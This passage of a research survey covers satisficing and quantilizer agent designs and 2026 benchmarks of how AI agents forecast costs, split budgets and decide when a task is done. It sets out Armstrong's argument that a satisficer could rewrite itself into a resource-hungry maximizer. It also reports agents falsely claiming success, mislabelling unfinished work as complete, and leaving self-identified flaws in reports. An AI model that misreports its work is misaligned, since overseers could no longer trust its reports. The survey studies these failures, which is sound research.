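Researchers in AI safety became interested in satisficing because an agent that maximizes some quantity might use every resource it can get, and an agent with a modest target seemed safer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom objected that such an agent might still use unlimited resources to become more certain that it had met the target.

Suppose a correct table of competitors is worth €1,000, the agent's table has a 10% chance of containing an error, and each further check halves that chance. The first check is worth €50, the second €25 and the third €12.50. If a check costs €20, the agent should stop after two. But if the agent's goal is only to be as sure as possible that the table is correct, it has no reason to stop, even though a correct table is a modest target. Each check lowers the chance of an error without bringing it to zero, and the goal doesn't account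 for the cost of checking.

Letting an agent stop when it is sure enough may not avoid the problem. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Armstrong (2011) argues that such an agent, called a satisficer, could meet its target by turning itself into a maximizer if it is able to modify itself. In the paper's example, an agent that makes paperclips has a target of nine and can stop once it is 90% sure that it has made ten. A maximizer would do at least as well by the agent's own measure, and rewriting itself may be simpler for the agent than working out a detailed plan.

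In the discussion of the post, a reader gives an example where a satisficer can succeed only by rewriting itself. Sally, a satisficer who aims for an average of nine paperclips, goes on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, she can take nine or turn them down and get ten. Sally knows that she would accept the nine, so she expects an average of only 8.5. A maximizer would turn down the nine to get ten, so it would expect an average of nine. Sally can reach her target by becoming a maximizer before the toss. Another reader points out that an agent that commits to a whole strategy in advance wouldn't need to rewrite itself, but it would have to turn down the nine paperclips, just as a maximizer would.

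Armstrong shows that becoming a maximizer can satisfy the agent's target, but not that the agent would choose to become one. Many other plans may satisfy the target too, and the definition of a satisficer doesn't determine which one it picks. This is a serious gap, because an agent told only to find ten competitors meets its target equally well with one subagent or fifty. A threshold on expected results even allows absurd gambles. Another reader notes that Armstrong's agent would be content with a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the expected number is ten.

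A budget would rule out fifty subagents for the battery maker's table. It would protect less reliably against an agent that could rewrite itself or obtain more resources, which is the kind Armstrong worries about.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a design that limits how unusual an agent's choices can be, because a maximizer may seriously damage anything its goal leaves out. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an AI that is told to win money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash.

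Taylor's design, the quantilizer, starts from a base distribution of actions or plans, such as the plans human analysts would make for the same job. It ranks these by estimated value, keeps the top fraction *q*, and picks one at random, with common plans more likely than rare ones. No plan can become more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the base distribution.

Suppose that one analyst in 1,000 would use a competitor's stolen customer list, and that this plan scores highest because the score ignores the theft. A maximizer would always pick it. A quantilizer that picks at random from the top 10% of plans would choose it 1% of the time, and one that picks from the top 1% would choose it 10% of the time. If the plans' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the stricter filter raises the average score from 0.95 to 0.995 but makes the theft ten times as likely.

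An introduction on the Effective Altruism Forum, *explained simply quantilizers*, suggests that users set the percentage, *q*, according to their tolerance for risk. This makes *q* another exchange rate, because it sets how much danger the user accepts for higher quality.

A quantilizer also limits overspending. If only one analyst in 1,000 would spend more than 100 hours on the report, a quantilizer that keeps the top 10% will spend that long at most 1% of the time. But the hours it usually spends are based on those of the analysts, whose time has a different price from its own and who work at a different speed, so it doesn't find the amount of effort that suits this owner.

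The protection depends on harmful plans being rare in the base distribution and on the agent treating each plan as a whole. If the agent makes 20 choices in a row and keeps the top 10% each time, a sequence can become up to 10²⁰ times more likely than in the base distribution, so the limit provides no protection. The agent could rank complete plans instead, but there are usually far too many to examine.

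### Aspiration-based agents

SatisfIA's *aspiration based non maximizing ai agent designs* describes a research project in which Jobst Heitzig and colleagues replace maximization with targets and constraints. In the simplest version, the agent tries to make the expected total of some quantity equal a target. An ordinary satisficer only has to reach a minimum, so producing as much as possible still meets its goal, whereas doing so would overshoot an exact target.

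The agent begins by using a model of its environment to calculate the lowest and highest totals it could achieve, on average, from each situation. It then repeats these steps:

1. It picks one action that it expects to lead to the target or less, and one that it expects to lead to the target or more.
2. It chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the average equal the target.
3. It sees what happens and sets a new target for the steps that remain.

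In a simplified version of SatisfIA's example, an agent wants four apples, but the market sells them in packs of three. It buys one pack with a probability of two thirds and two packs with a probability of one third, so it gets four apples on average. SatisfIA proves that the method achieves the target on average whenever the target is possible and the model is correct.

An agent can meet its target on average and still cause terrible outcomes. SatisfIA warns that an agent told to restore the Earth's average temperature could choose at random between causing an ice age and causing runaway warming. The design therefore needs additional rules that favour moderate actions, and simple rules can fail. In one test case, the agent has a week to collect 14 apples and can collect at most six a day, so the target alone doesn't determine how it should spread the work. Under one rule meant to avoid extremes,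 it collected the maximum on each of the first two days, while under another it did nothing for four days and then had to collect the maximum at the end. Both rules looked only one step ahead.

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to several quantities at once, without combining them into a single score. The user describes a region of acceptable results, called the aspiration set, and the agent keeps its expected totals inside it. At each step the agent can choose one action freely, for instance because it seems safe, and mix in other actions to correct any drift away from the region.

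Their example is an order for ten pieces of fruit, oranges or apples in any combination, for at most €1 each. The agent needs no further information about value, but the order already makes oranges and apples interchangeable and sets the most the buyer will pay for either. Dima and colleagues acknowledge that "any trade-offs are built into the aspiration set itself". They also suggest that a higher-level planner could produce aspiration sets by dividing a large goal into subtasks. That planner would then have to make the tradeoffs.

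This design prevents overspending on a resource only if the user includes that resource in the region. If the goal is a report within 6 to 8 hours, a ninth hour does not help the agent meet it. The design does not limit resources that the user leaves out. Armstrong's objection also remains partly open, since SatisfIA acknowledges that an agent might get someone else to do the maximizing and leaves that problem for later work.

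The guarantee requires a finite model with correct probabilities, in which the agent never returns to an earlier situation. SatisfIA also calls for programmers to write the decision rule explicitly instead of letting it emerge from training, which excludes an agent whose choices come directly from a language model. A developer could still give such an agent a range of acceptable results and hours, but the guarantee would not apply.

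### How wrong a threshold can be

A threshold is often the easiest way for a principal to express a tradeoff. Simon's chess player only has to recognise a clearly good position, without scoring every one. Similarly, the battery maker may not be able to say what each point on a distributor's score is worth, but may know that a firm with a warehouse and experience selling bicycles would be good enough.

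The threshold also doesn't have to be exact. For the search with a perfect distributor worth €5,000, these are the average gains after paying for the agent's time:

| Threshold | When an hour is worth €100 | When an hour is worth €400 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | €3,550 | €2,950 |
| 0.60 | €3,750 | €3,000 |
| 0.70 | €3,917 | €2,917 |
| 0.80 | €4,000 | €2,500 |
| 0.90 | €3,750 | €750 |
| 0.95 | €2,875 | a loss of €3,125 |

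When an hour is worth €100, any threshold from 0.6 to 0.9 gives the owner at least 94% of the best possible result. An owner with only a vague idea of what an hour is worth can therefore do well by choosing a sensible-sounding number. When an hour is worth €400, thresholds from 0.5 to 0.7 are almost equally good, but 0.9 loses three quarters of the gain.

Setting the threshold too high is much riskier than setting it too low. An agent with a low threshold stops early and gets a mediocre distributor, while one with a very high threshold may search for a long time before any candidate passes. An unsure owner should choose a lower number or limit the agent's effort. With a threshold of 0.9 and hours worth €400, a limit of three candidates raises the average gain from €750 to about €2,660, if the agent keeps the best candidate it has seen.

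## How well do current agents forecast costs and divide a budget?

Even if the battery maker has told its agent how to weight coverage and fact-checking, what an hour is worth, and that the limit is €400, the agent still has to predict how much time and money each part of the report will take, divide the budget accordingly, and revise the division as the work goes on. Researchers have tested these skills mainly on coding, puzzles and question answering, where results are easy to check.

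### What coding agents spend

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) recorded the token use of eight models on 500 real bug reports from open-source software. Each model ran inside the OpenHands coding agent and attempted every bug four times. On average, a bug took about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code, mostly because the agent feeds its growing history back into the model at every step.

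Token use varied a lot even for the same model and bug. The longest of the four attempts typically used about twice as many tokens as the shortest, and could use up to 30 times as many. Accuracy rose slightly from the shortest attempt to the next shortest and then levelled off. In the attempts that used the most tokens, agents kept opening and editing the same files. Lowering the token limit might still do harm, because an attempt that runs into trouble tends both to use more tokens and to fail more often.

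Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per bug than GPT-5. All eight models solved 230 of the bugs, and none solved another 100. Ideally, an agent would give up early on the second group, but the models generally used more tokens per bug on it than on the first. The increase was less than half a million tokens for GPT-5 and about 2 million for Kimi-K2.

Bai and colleagues also asked models to predict their own token use after looking at the code but before starting the repair. The correlation between predicted and actual use was at most 0.39, and all the models tended to underestimate. Human judgment isn't a much better guide. About 7% of the bugs that experts expected a programmer to fix within 15 minutes took more tokens than the average bug rated at over an hour. Such weak forecasts can still help a user spot jobs that are likely to be expensive, but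 they are a poor basis for a hard cap. More hopefully, *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports that a cheap probe can predict the cost of a new coding task and that a more careful task description substantially reduces spending on some tasks.

### Forecasting the rest of a run

An agent that starts with a bad estimate could correct it as it learns more about the job. Lin and colleagues, who built the warehouse simulation, tested whether agents do this. They used five models (GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B) in four environments: the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, questions that require several searches, software bugs, and the warehouse.

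Each model first worked through a task while the researchers logged the tokens used in every turn. They then replayed the log to the same model, pausing after each turn to ask how many more tokens it would need to finish. The model could see only its work and token use up to that point. It had to give a range, such as 800 to 1,200 tokens, or answer "impossible". The researchers compared these answers with the number of tokens the rest of the run had used. Asking after the run keeps the tokens used for forecasting out of the count, but it also means that no agent could act on its forecasts.

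Agents' success at the tasks correlated only weakly with their forecasting skill. The correlation was about 0.35, although the paper is inconsistent about whether this refers to the cost ranges or to the judgments of whether success was possible. On the search questions, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest success rate, 75.8%, but in its successful runs the true remaining cost fell inside its predicted range only 23.1% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a slightly lower success rate, 71.1%, but its ranges contained the true remaining cost 36.5% of the time.

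In all 20 combinations of model and environment, forecasts that missed were too low more often than too high, and weaker models tended to be more optimistic than stronger ones. An agent with this bias would start more chapters of the market report than it could finish.

Models also detected failure late. In runs that eventually failed, they still predicted that success was possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. This share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

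Even late warnings can save money. Lin and colleagues calculated that if the software ended a run the first time the model answered "impossible", it would save between 28% and 64% of the tokens used in failed runs, depending on the model, and lower the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. GPT-5.2 Instant would save the most but gave the most false alarms, answering "impossible" at 6.6% of the points tested in successful runs. Claude Opus 4.7 did so at 2.2% and would save the least. The rule would save almost nothing on the search questions because those runs were too short.

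Whether a firm should adopt this rule depends on how much a successful job is worth. Suppose that 40 of every 100 jobs fail, that each failure costs €5, and that the rule saves half of that €200 but also stops three jobs that would have succeeded. The firm saves €100 and loses three successful jobs, so the rule is worthwhile only if a successful job is worth less than about €33. The firm can get every number in this calculation from the agent's records except the value of a successful job.

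Training helps with part of the problem. Training on examples raised the accuracy of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, at judging whether a Sokoban run could succeed from 25.5% to about 90%. Its predicted cost ranges improved less, with 47% containing the true cost after further training by trial and error. Training on much wider ranges raised this figure above 90%, but their midpoints were then typically off by 170%, which made the ranges too vague to plan with. The skill also transferred poorly to other kinds of task, where models earned only 17% to 36% of their original score.

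### Sharing one budget among several problems

*R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can choose between jobs, which forecasting one job at a time doesn't show. It gave models sets of six problems in mathematics, programming or abstract reasoning, with one budget for each set. The budget was either 20% or 80% of what the model used when it had no limit. The researchers also ran each problem separately at several budgets to measure how often the model could solve it at each level, then used these results to calculate the best division of the shared budget.

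For six leading models, this division would have solved more problems than the model did in 71 of 72 comparisons and tied in the other. This is a demanding comparison, because no agent could know in advance exactly how hard each problem would be. But an equal split requires no such knowledge, and it beat three of the six models when they worked without tools under the looser budget. That result slightly favors the equal split, which got credit for a problem if any recorded attempt had solved it within a sixth of the budget.

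With the tight budget, the most common reason models missed problems they could have solved was that they had used up the budget on others. With the looser one, they more often stopped after partial progress. The longer prompt explains little of the gap. When Wang and colleagues showed two models all six problems but asked them to solve only one, success fell by an average of 1.1 percentage points. General ability also explains little of the gap, since models with nearly the same overall score on other benchmarks lost very different amounts when problems shared a budget.

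### Investing in a reusable tool

Some work takes extra effort at first but saves effort later. If the battery maker's agent has to convert 60 sales tables into one format, it can write a script. That takes longer than converting one table by hand, so it would be wasteful for a single table, but the script can then convert all 60 with almost no further work.

*AllocBench* (Wang and Xu, 2026) tests whether models make such investments sensibly. In each run, a model is given 60 numerical problems of eight types, one at a time, and may write at most three scripts. A script can solve every later problem of its type. Three types make up 85% of the problems on average, but the model isn't told this. At least one rare type always appears among the first three problems, so a model that writes a script for every new type is likely to waste part of its allowance and would do better to wait until a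 type appears a second time.

Wang and Xu gave the models the same decision in four forms. In the most abstract one, coloured balls replace the problems, and the model may keep up to three colours. In the second, it sees real problems and claims a type simply by saying so. In the third, it has to submit code to claim a type, but the score doesn't depend on whether the code works. The fourth requires working scripts. The table gives the share of choices that each model made the first time it saw a type:

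| Model | Coloured balls | Claim only | Claim with code | Working script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 33% | 99% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 0% | 92% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15% | 29% | 85% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24% | 0% | 39% | 100% |

All four models usually waited for evidence in the ball game but almost never did when they had to write working scripts. For three of them, having to write any code was enough to change their behaviour. In the ball game, Opus noted that it was too early to commit. When writing scripts, it considered only the current problem and mentioned the budget only when one script was left.

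How much this haste lowers the score depends on the problems. On the benchmark's sequences, waiting for a second appearance earns 43.0 points per run and choosing immediately earns 34.6. But Wang and Xu also calculate that if the types' frequencies are random, the two strategies earn 37.0 and 36.7. A model that knows nothing about the frequencies therefore has little reason to wait before writing a script. The same model chose very differently on the same sequence once it had to write code, which is stronger evidence of a weakness.

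Training on the abstract version didn't fix this. Wang and Xu trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, on the ball game, and the share of choices it made at first sight fell from 74% to 6%. This change carried over when coins or arrows replaced the balls. On numerical problems, however, its timing was statistically indistinguishable from the untrained model's, even when it only had to claim a type. This was a single attempt with one model, so a different method might succeed. Until one does, developers can't assume that an agent trained to budget in simple games will do the same in its real work.

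### Separate controllers

Wang and Xu suggest having one agent decide which tools to build and another build them, because the models budgeted much better when they didn't have to write code. The planners for fixed workflows and other systems from 2026 also separate budgeting from the work.

In *PORA*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small controller that decides, before each of an agent's actions, whether the model may think briefly or at length. In one set-up, the agent has 8,192 thinking tokens for the whole task, and each step gets either 128 or 1,024. To learn when the longer allowance is worth using, the system runs a task to the end twice from the same point, once with each allowance, and compares the results and total tokens used. More thinking can save tokens overall if it prevents a mistake the agent would have to repair later.

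When the agent is working, the controller calculates

*U* = *Q* + *λG* − *p*₁*O* − *p*₂*H*

and grants the longer allowance if *U* is at least zero. *Q* is the predicted improvement in the final result, and *G* is the predicted saving in later processing. *O* measures how large the extra allowance is compared with the remaining budget. *H* measures how far a long allowance now would leave the agent short of even brief thinking in later steps. The controller learns the prices *p*₁ and *p*₂ during training.

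Yan and colleagues compared the controller with fixed allowances in the same agent. These are the success rates:

| Task | Always short | Always long | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 68.3% | 73.0% | 73.8% |
| Mathematics | 91.8% | 95.0% | 95.4% |
| Customer service | 70.0% | 70.0% | 72.5% |
| Memory, stored as key-value pairs | 74.2% | 73.5% | 77.4% |
| Memory, searched by similarity | 71.0% | 74.8% | 81.3% |
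| Memory, stored as summaries | 79.4% | 83.9% | 81.3% |

In programming and mathematics, the controller solved only one or two more problems than the agent that always thought at length, but it used 50.6% fewer tokens in programming and 31.2% fewer model requests in mathematics. On the last memory task, the agent that always thought at length did better.

The learned prices act like the shadow price of a limit, because they reflect what the agent will need later in the same task. The researchers set the other coefficient, *λ*, which controls the trade-off between quality and processing. When they doubled it in the mathematics test, requests fell from 689 to 655 and correct answers from 476 to 474. A principal could use *λ* to specify how much a correct answer is worth, but the experiment did not include a principal who wanted anything other than the default.

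Tree search uses the remaining budget to choose which line of research to continue. In *Spend Less, Reason Better*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2026) had a model score the progress of each step in several competing lines. A line with score *V* gets the next step with a probability proportional to *V*^(1/*r*), where *r* is the remaining fraction of whichever budget is scarcer, tokens or tool calls. If two lines have scores of 0.8 and 0.4, the better one gets the next step two thirds of the time with a full budget, and 94% of the time with a quarter of the budget left. The agent therefore explores several lines at first and later concentrates on the highest-scoring one.

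On questions that require facts from several documents, a small open model using this method answered 33.8% exactly right with at most 5 tool calls. The same model answered 33.4% right with up to 20 calls when it made independent attempts and took a majority vote. Much of the gain came from the budget rule. With a limit of 10 calls, the tree search scored 30.9% without the rule and 38.8% with it. But the method generally keeps searching until the budget is gone, even after it has found an answer, so it wastes calls if the budget it is given is too large.

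Fang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents*, added a controller that chooses at each step whether to search, break the question into smaller ones, or answer, under separate limits on tokens and tool calls. It estimates the value of each option, subtracts a penalty that grows as the remaining budget shrinks, divides the result by the resources that option would use, and picks the option with the highest score. On four sets of questions, its answers overlapped with the correct ones 5.7% to 18.4% more than those from tree search. The budget penalty contributed more than any other part of the scoring rule.

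But with a larger model, Qwen3.5-122B, older methods did better in several comparisons at higher budgets. Larger budgets also sometimes produced worse answers. On one set, the overlap score fell from 0.60 with two tool calls and 300 tokens to 0.56 with three calls and 500 tokens. These budgets are far smaller than those of a research agent that works for hours.

*Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that Meta tested on much longer jobs. The controller repeatedly reviews what the agent has established, lists possible next steps, weighs them against the remaining budget, and assigns the chosen work. It lists the options before it considers the budget so that it doesn't overlook valuable ones that would use much of the budget. With up to 1,200 model calls to reconstruct a program, the system passed 71.5% of tests using GPT-5.5, while OpenAI's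 Codex passed 58.0% with the same model. A simpler controller with the same workers and budget passed 63.7%, so the more careful deliberation accounts for about 8 of the 13.5 points. The deliberation uses part of the budget, which can make results worse when the budget is small.

### Does spending follow the principal's priorities?

In all these tests, the researchers chose the objective. Each problem in the six-problem sets was worth one point, as was each problem covered by a script. The search agents only had to answer correctly. Most of the tests also treated each budget as a separate hard limit. In Fang and colleagues' experiment, an agent that had used its last search couldn't trade spare tokens for another, though a user who pays a single bill might want it to. Lin and colleagues leave substitution between budgets to future work. The tests therefore measure how efficiently an agent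 pursues a given score within given limits. An agent could do well on all of them without being able to tell whether its principal would prefer a cheaper report or a more accurate one.

A few experiments come closer by changing a budget or a price. *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gave agents tasks with a stated budget and a price for every action. A keyword search costs 18 units, a deep research tool 260, and help from a person 520. Some questions need only the cheap search, while others need deep research. When the researchers raised GPT-5.4's budget from below the cost of the expensive route to above it, the model took that route on only 3% of tasks, up from 0%. Other models overspent. Gemini 2.5 Pro exceeded its budget on 99% of the questions that a cheap search could answer.

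Wang and Xu varied the price of a tool directly, but only for Claude Haiku 4.5. Each covered problem was worth one point, and each tool cost 0, 10, 20 or 24 points. At 24 points, almost no problem type appeared often enough to repay the cost. With a limit of three purchases, Haiku bought 23% of new colours at first sight in the ball game when tools were free, and 6% when they cost 24 points. When it had to write code, it bought nearly every new type at first sight at both prices.

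Even in the ball game, Haiku responded only partly to price. It became more selective about which colours to buy, but at the highest price it still bought at least one in every run and lost an average of 33 points. It would have scored zero by buying nothing. Missing information may partly explain such failures. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) found that agents explored poorly under varying costs and uncertainty, but did better when given explicit estimates of what they were likely to find.

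In these experiments, the models were given a budget or a price. Without one, models trade money for quality at very different rates. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) had 28 models choose between real New York hotels without telling them what the guest cared about, then used the choices to estimate how much each model would pay for one more point on a ten-point review score. For the 20 models with reliable estimates, the amount ranged from $68 to $1,071 on a $250 room. The amounts depend on the format of the question, but the models' ranking stays much the same. On identical tasks, the average price of the chosen hotels ranged from $247 to $393 a night, depending on the model.

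Even closely related models differed in how much they would pay for the extra point: $107 for GPT-5.4, $222 for GPT-5.4 Mini and $500 for GPT-5.4 Nano. A firm that switches to a smaller model to save on tokens may therefore get an agent with different spending priorities.

Software with an explicit exchange rate does respond to it. In *RouteAlign* (2026), which picks a language model for each request, adding a preference for lower cost reduced spending from $124.82 to $110.42. The system's formula guarantees some response, whereas an agent given its principal's priorities in ordinary language has to work out what they imply for its budget.

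No 2026 study seems to have tested this last step directly by changing only the principal's stated priorities and measuring whether the agent divides its budget differently in response. A researcher could test it with the market report by telling the agent in one run that the owner cares twice as much about coverage as about fact-checking, and in another run the reverse. If both runs had the same 10-hour limit, an agent that understood the instruction should shift a large part of its time from one subtask to the other.

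## How well do current agents recognise that a task is finished?

Besides dividing its budget, an agent has to notice when a subtask or the whole job is finished. One error is a premature stop, which ends the work before it meets its completion criterion, as when the battery maker's agent delivers a table of seven competitors although the owner asked for ten. The other is a late stop, which comes after the work has met the criterion or after the evidence has shown that more effort won't help. For example, the agent might keep looking after it has found all ten competitors, or query a database forty times when it is down.

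Experiments have to measure both how often agents stop too early and how often they continue after the task is finished, because an agent can avoid either error completely by always making the other, for example by never stopping.

### Stopping too early

In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models as controllers of a simulated household robot. Each model saw the house only through the robot's camera and received no signal that an action had worked. It had to end each of 1,000 episodes with a report, for example that it had succeeded or that a lamp was on. A program compared the report with the true state of the simulation, so the researchers could tell models that failed the task from those that completed it without recognising it.

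GPT-5.4 ended 54.0% of episodes with a false report, and Claude Sonnet 4 ended 69.9% that way. Few false claims of success were near misses. In the ten models that the researchers studied most closely, between 65% and 88% of these claims came when the robot had made no progress. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model may misjudge the state of the house or may make the report just to end the episode, and their data fit both explanations. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and camera images are harder to interpret than the text that most office agents work with, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a current research agent would make false reports.

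Agents stop prematurely in a different way on long office tasks. In *SkillHorizon*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) gave five models 1,050 tasks, such as reconciling invoices or arranging flights, in seven simulated business settings. They built large tasks by linking many small ones, each with a goal that a program could check. They measured task size by the number of tokens that a working solution exchanged with its tools, which ranged from 64,000 or fewer to about a million. Each agent could make as many tool calls as that solution needed, plus a margin for mistakes.

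The average share of goals that agents met fell from 90.4% on the smallest tasks to 46.8% on the largest. The limit on tool calls explains little of this, since only 169 of the 2,826 unsuccessful runs ended because the agent had used up its calls. Among failed final answers, the share submitted with less than a quarter of the goals met and more than half of the calls unused rose from 2.4% on the smallest tasks to 54.0% on the largest. The harness prompted every agent to confirm its decision to end the task, so these submissions were not slips.

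Extra calls helped the agents that kept going. Liu and colleagues looked at runs that had failed at least one business check by the time they had made as many calls as the working solution. Among the largest tasks, 5.3% of these runs had succeeded by that point, and 27.4% had by the end of the extra allowance.

An agent that stopped early in this experiment may have known it hadn't finished, because the instructions allowed it to end an incomplete task if it explained what remained. The 54.0% includes both these agents and those that falsely claimed success. The two problems need different remedies, since a completion check would catch a false claim but wouldn't stop an agent from openly giving up.

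Research tasks add a third pattern, in which the agent delivers a complete report that contains unfinished work. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turned published papers into 100 research tasks and ran eight combinations of model and harness on each. The agent received a summary of earlier findings and an unresolved puzzle. It had to plan a study, search the literature, run the study, write a report and then review it. An AI judge checked the files from all 800 runs for 45 kinds of failure. It agreed with experts on 92.1% of the labels in the 50 runs they had also labelled.

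One of the 45 is premature termination, which Fei and colleagues define as giving up at the first sign of technical difficulty. It seems to have been fairly rare, since it and two other failures to change course (fiddling with minor settings and persisting with a dead end) together made up about 3% of the failures the judge recorded. Agents much more often ended one part of the work too soon. In 54.9% of runs they stopped searching the literature with important sources unread, and in 82.5% they submitted the report without fixing a serious flaw they had found in their own review.

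For example, one agent compared a simple model with a neural network for forecasting the energy used in heating and cooling, and reported that the simple model's error was 22.4% lower. But the neural network had barely learned anything. In its own review, the agent called this main finding uninterpretable, but it left the finding at the start of the abstract, even though a fix would have taken about one line of code.

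A single run can also contain both errors. Another agent was scored on its average result across six mathematical problems. It correctly identified the problem that was dragging down the average, with a result of −12.1, and made one more attempt at it. When that failed, it switched to a problem where it was already ahead of the reference solution and raised that result from 0.38 to 0.79. This improved the average by 0.07, whereas halving the deficit on the worst problem would have improved it by about 1. The agent had concluded that a lack of data limited further progress on that problem, which may have been true, but it didn't test this further.

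### Continuing too long

The agents in Lin and colleagues' forecasting experiment recognised failing runs late. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* describes agents that recognised failure almost at once but carried on. Seven agents had to answer questions that required combining two facts, using eight actions and a search tool that covered ten paragraphs. The researchers then made the tool return irrelevant paragraphs. In some runs it recovered after one, two or three failures, so giving up at the first bad result would also have been a mistake. The researchers asked the agents to assess each result in a separate copy of the conversation, so the question did not affect the run.

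The models called irrelevant results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after five such results in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and answered only one of them. When forced to answer at that point, it got 114 right.

To find out what the agents were responding to, the researchers compared runs at the same step. In some, every result so far had been useless, while in others the latest result was useless but an earlier one had been useful. An agent that acts on repeated failure should answer more often in the first case, while one that goes by the number of steps should answer equally often in both. The four open-weight models they tested answered less often in the first case, by 2 to 11 percentage points. The difference is partly sensible, because an earlier useful result gives the agent something to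 base an answer on. But after allowing for this statistically, the researchers found that each further useless result lowered the smaller models' chance of answering by one or two percentage points, when it should have raised it.

Several changes to the instructions affected when the agents stopped without making them respond much more to the evidence:

- **Permission to answer from memory** made little difference to two of the three small models. The third, Qwen3-8B, began to stop indiscriminately. On 55% of the questions where the tool would have recovered after three failures, it answered before seeing any real result.
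- **A stated budget** made the small models wait for the deadline, as described earlier. When the tool stayed broken, they gave between 51% and 79% of their answers on the last permitted action.
- **A price for each search**, set at a twentieth of the value of a correct answer, left the small models waiting for the deadline. Claude Haiku 4.5 went to the other extreme and answered almost every question, whatever the evidence.
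- **A running count of useless results** did not make the small models stop on the count.

Larger models did somewhat better. With a stated budget of eight actions, Qwen3-32B usually answered around the sixth, though mostly because of elapsed time. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent whose stopping partly followed the evidence without prompting.

Agents also continue after they have succeeded. In the household simulation, InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 of the 1,000 episodes. In 201 of those, it never reported this and used up its remaining steps, mostly by moving around the house. Doubao-Seed-1.8 reached the goal about as often, in 40.4% of episodes, but reported this correctly in 37.1%, compared with 17.4% for InternVL. When the models that Chen and colleagues studied reported correctly, they did so within two steps of reaching the goal on average, so the main problem was failing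 to recognise success at all rather than recognising it late.

Helping a model with the task can replace false reports with missing ones. With feedback telling the robot when something blocked its path or an object was too far away, Claude Sonnet 4's false reports fell by 23 percentage points, but episodes with no report rose by 8.5 points. Its rate of correctly reported success rose by only 0.9 points, compared with 13 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which already reported fairly reliably.

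### Reporting progress along the way

A lead agent or a person may rely on an agent's progress reports to decide whether to continue the work. Wang and colleagues, who surveyed the 17 agent frameworks, also tested how accurate such reports are in τ²-bench, a customer-service simulation in which agents solve problems such as a slow phone connection. They told the agent to end every message to the customer with a label for one of four stages: gathering information, ready to act, partly done, or complete. A program then replayed the conversation up to each message and worked out the correct stage from the state of the simulation.

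GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 correctly identified their stage of the task more than 90% of the time before they acted and almost 90% of the time after they had finished, but only 6% to 12% of the time in between. When they were wrong, they usually named a stage they had already passed. In the five models that were weakest mid-task, false claims of completion made up 10% to 18% of mid-task errors.

Three newer models had the opposite weakness. Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 were right 74% to 100% of the time in the middle of a task, but only 48% to 64% of the time after it was complete. All their errors at that stage described finished work as unfinished. (GPT-6 Astra's figures ignore a formatting fault that would have made all its labels invalid.)

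The newer models may have kept tasks open out of caution rather than confusion. They tended to wait until the customer indicated that the problem was solved, although Wang and colleagues identified such messages only by keywords. The benchmark counts a task as complete when the settings are right, but a good human technician might also wait for the customer to confirm that the problem is solved.

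In a separate test with scripted conversations, the researchers took away a tool that the agent needed and assigned the remaining step to another system. False reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%, although the task was no closer to being finished. Perhaps the models were reporting that their own part was over. If a subagent does this, a lead agent may conclude that a chapter is complete when nobody has written its ending.

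### Letting software decide

If agents don't reliably act on their own judgements, the harness can force them to stop. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* tested a rule that forced the agent to answer after five useless results in a row. Average success across six conditions, ranging from a working search tool to one that never recovered, rose for all four open-weight models and from 50.1% to 59.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. With the rule in place, doubling the budget no longer delayed the answers.

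The rule requires judging every result, which took three to five extra model calls per question. For models that write out their reasoning, searching it for keywords worked almost as well. The researchers chose a threshold of five for a tool that recovered after at most three failures. If a source recovers more slowly, the rule can stop the agent just before the source starts working again.

Liu's completion checker addresses the opposite error. It works in four steps:

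1. Someone other than the agent writes a contract before the run. It lists the required answers and specifies the subject, dates, amount of evidence and permitted calculations for each.
2. The software keeps a receipt for every tool call, recording what the agent requested, what it got back and whether the call succeeded.
3. When the agent wants to stop, it submits a certificate. For each answer, this gives the value, the receipts that support it and the calculation that produced it.
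4. A conventional program, with no language model, checks the certificate. Every required answer must be there, every receipt must be valid and match the required subject and dates, and repeating the calculation must give the same value. If any check fails, the program returns the reasons and the run continues.

If the contract for the market report requires the 2025 sales figure for cargo bikes in Germany, an agent that has found only the 2024 figure, or the Austrian one, can't end the run, however convincing its summary is. In tests on recorded cases, removing the check for missing answers let through all 36 certificates that lacked an answer. Removing the repeated calculation let through all 36 certificates that contained an altered value.

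Liu then tested the method on running agents, with 22 short artificial tasks in the main analysis. Each run started either with enough evidence to finish or with something missing that the agent could still obtain. The agent could take up to four decisions and make three more tool calls. With three runs from each starting point, every stopping method faced 66 complete cases and 66 incomplete ones:

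| What decided when to stop | Stopped too early (of 66) | Continued needlessly (of 66) | Finished with supported answers (of 132) |
|---|---|---|---|
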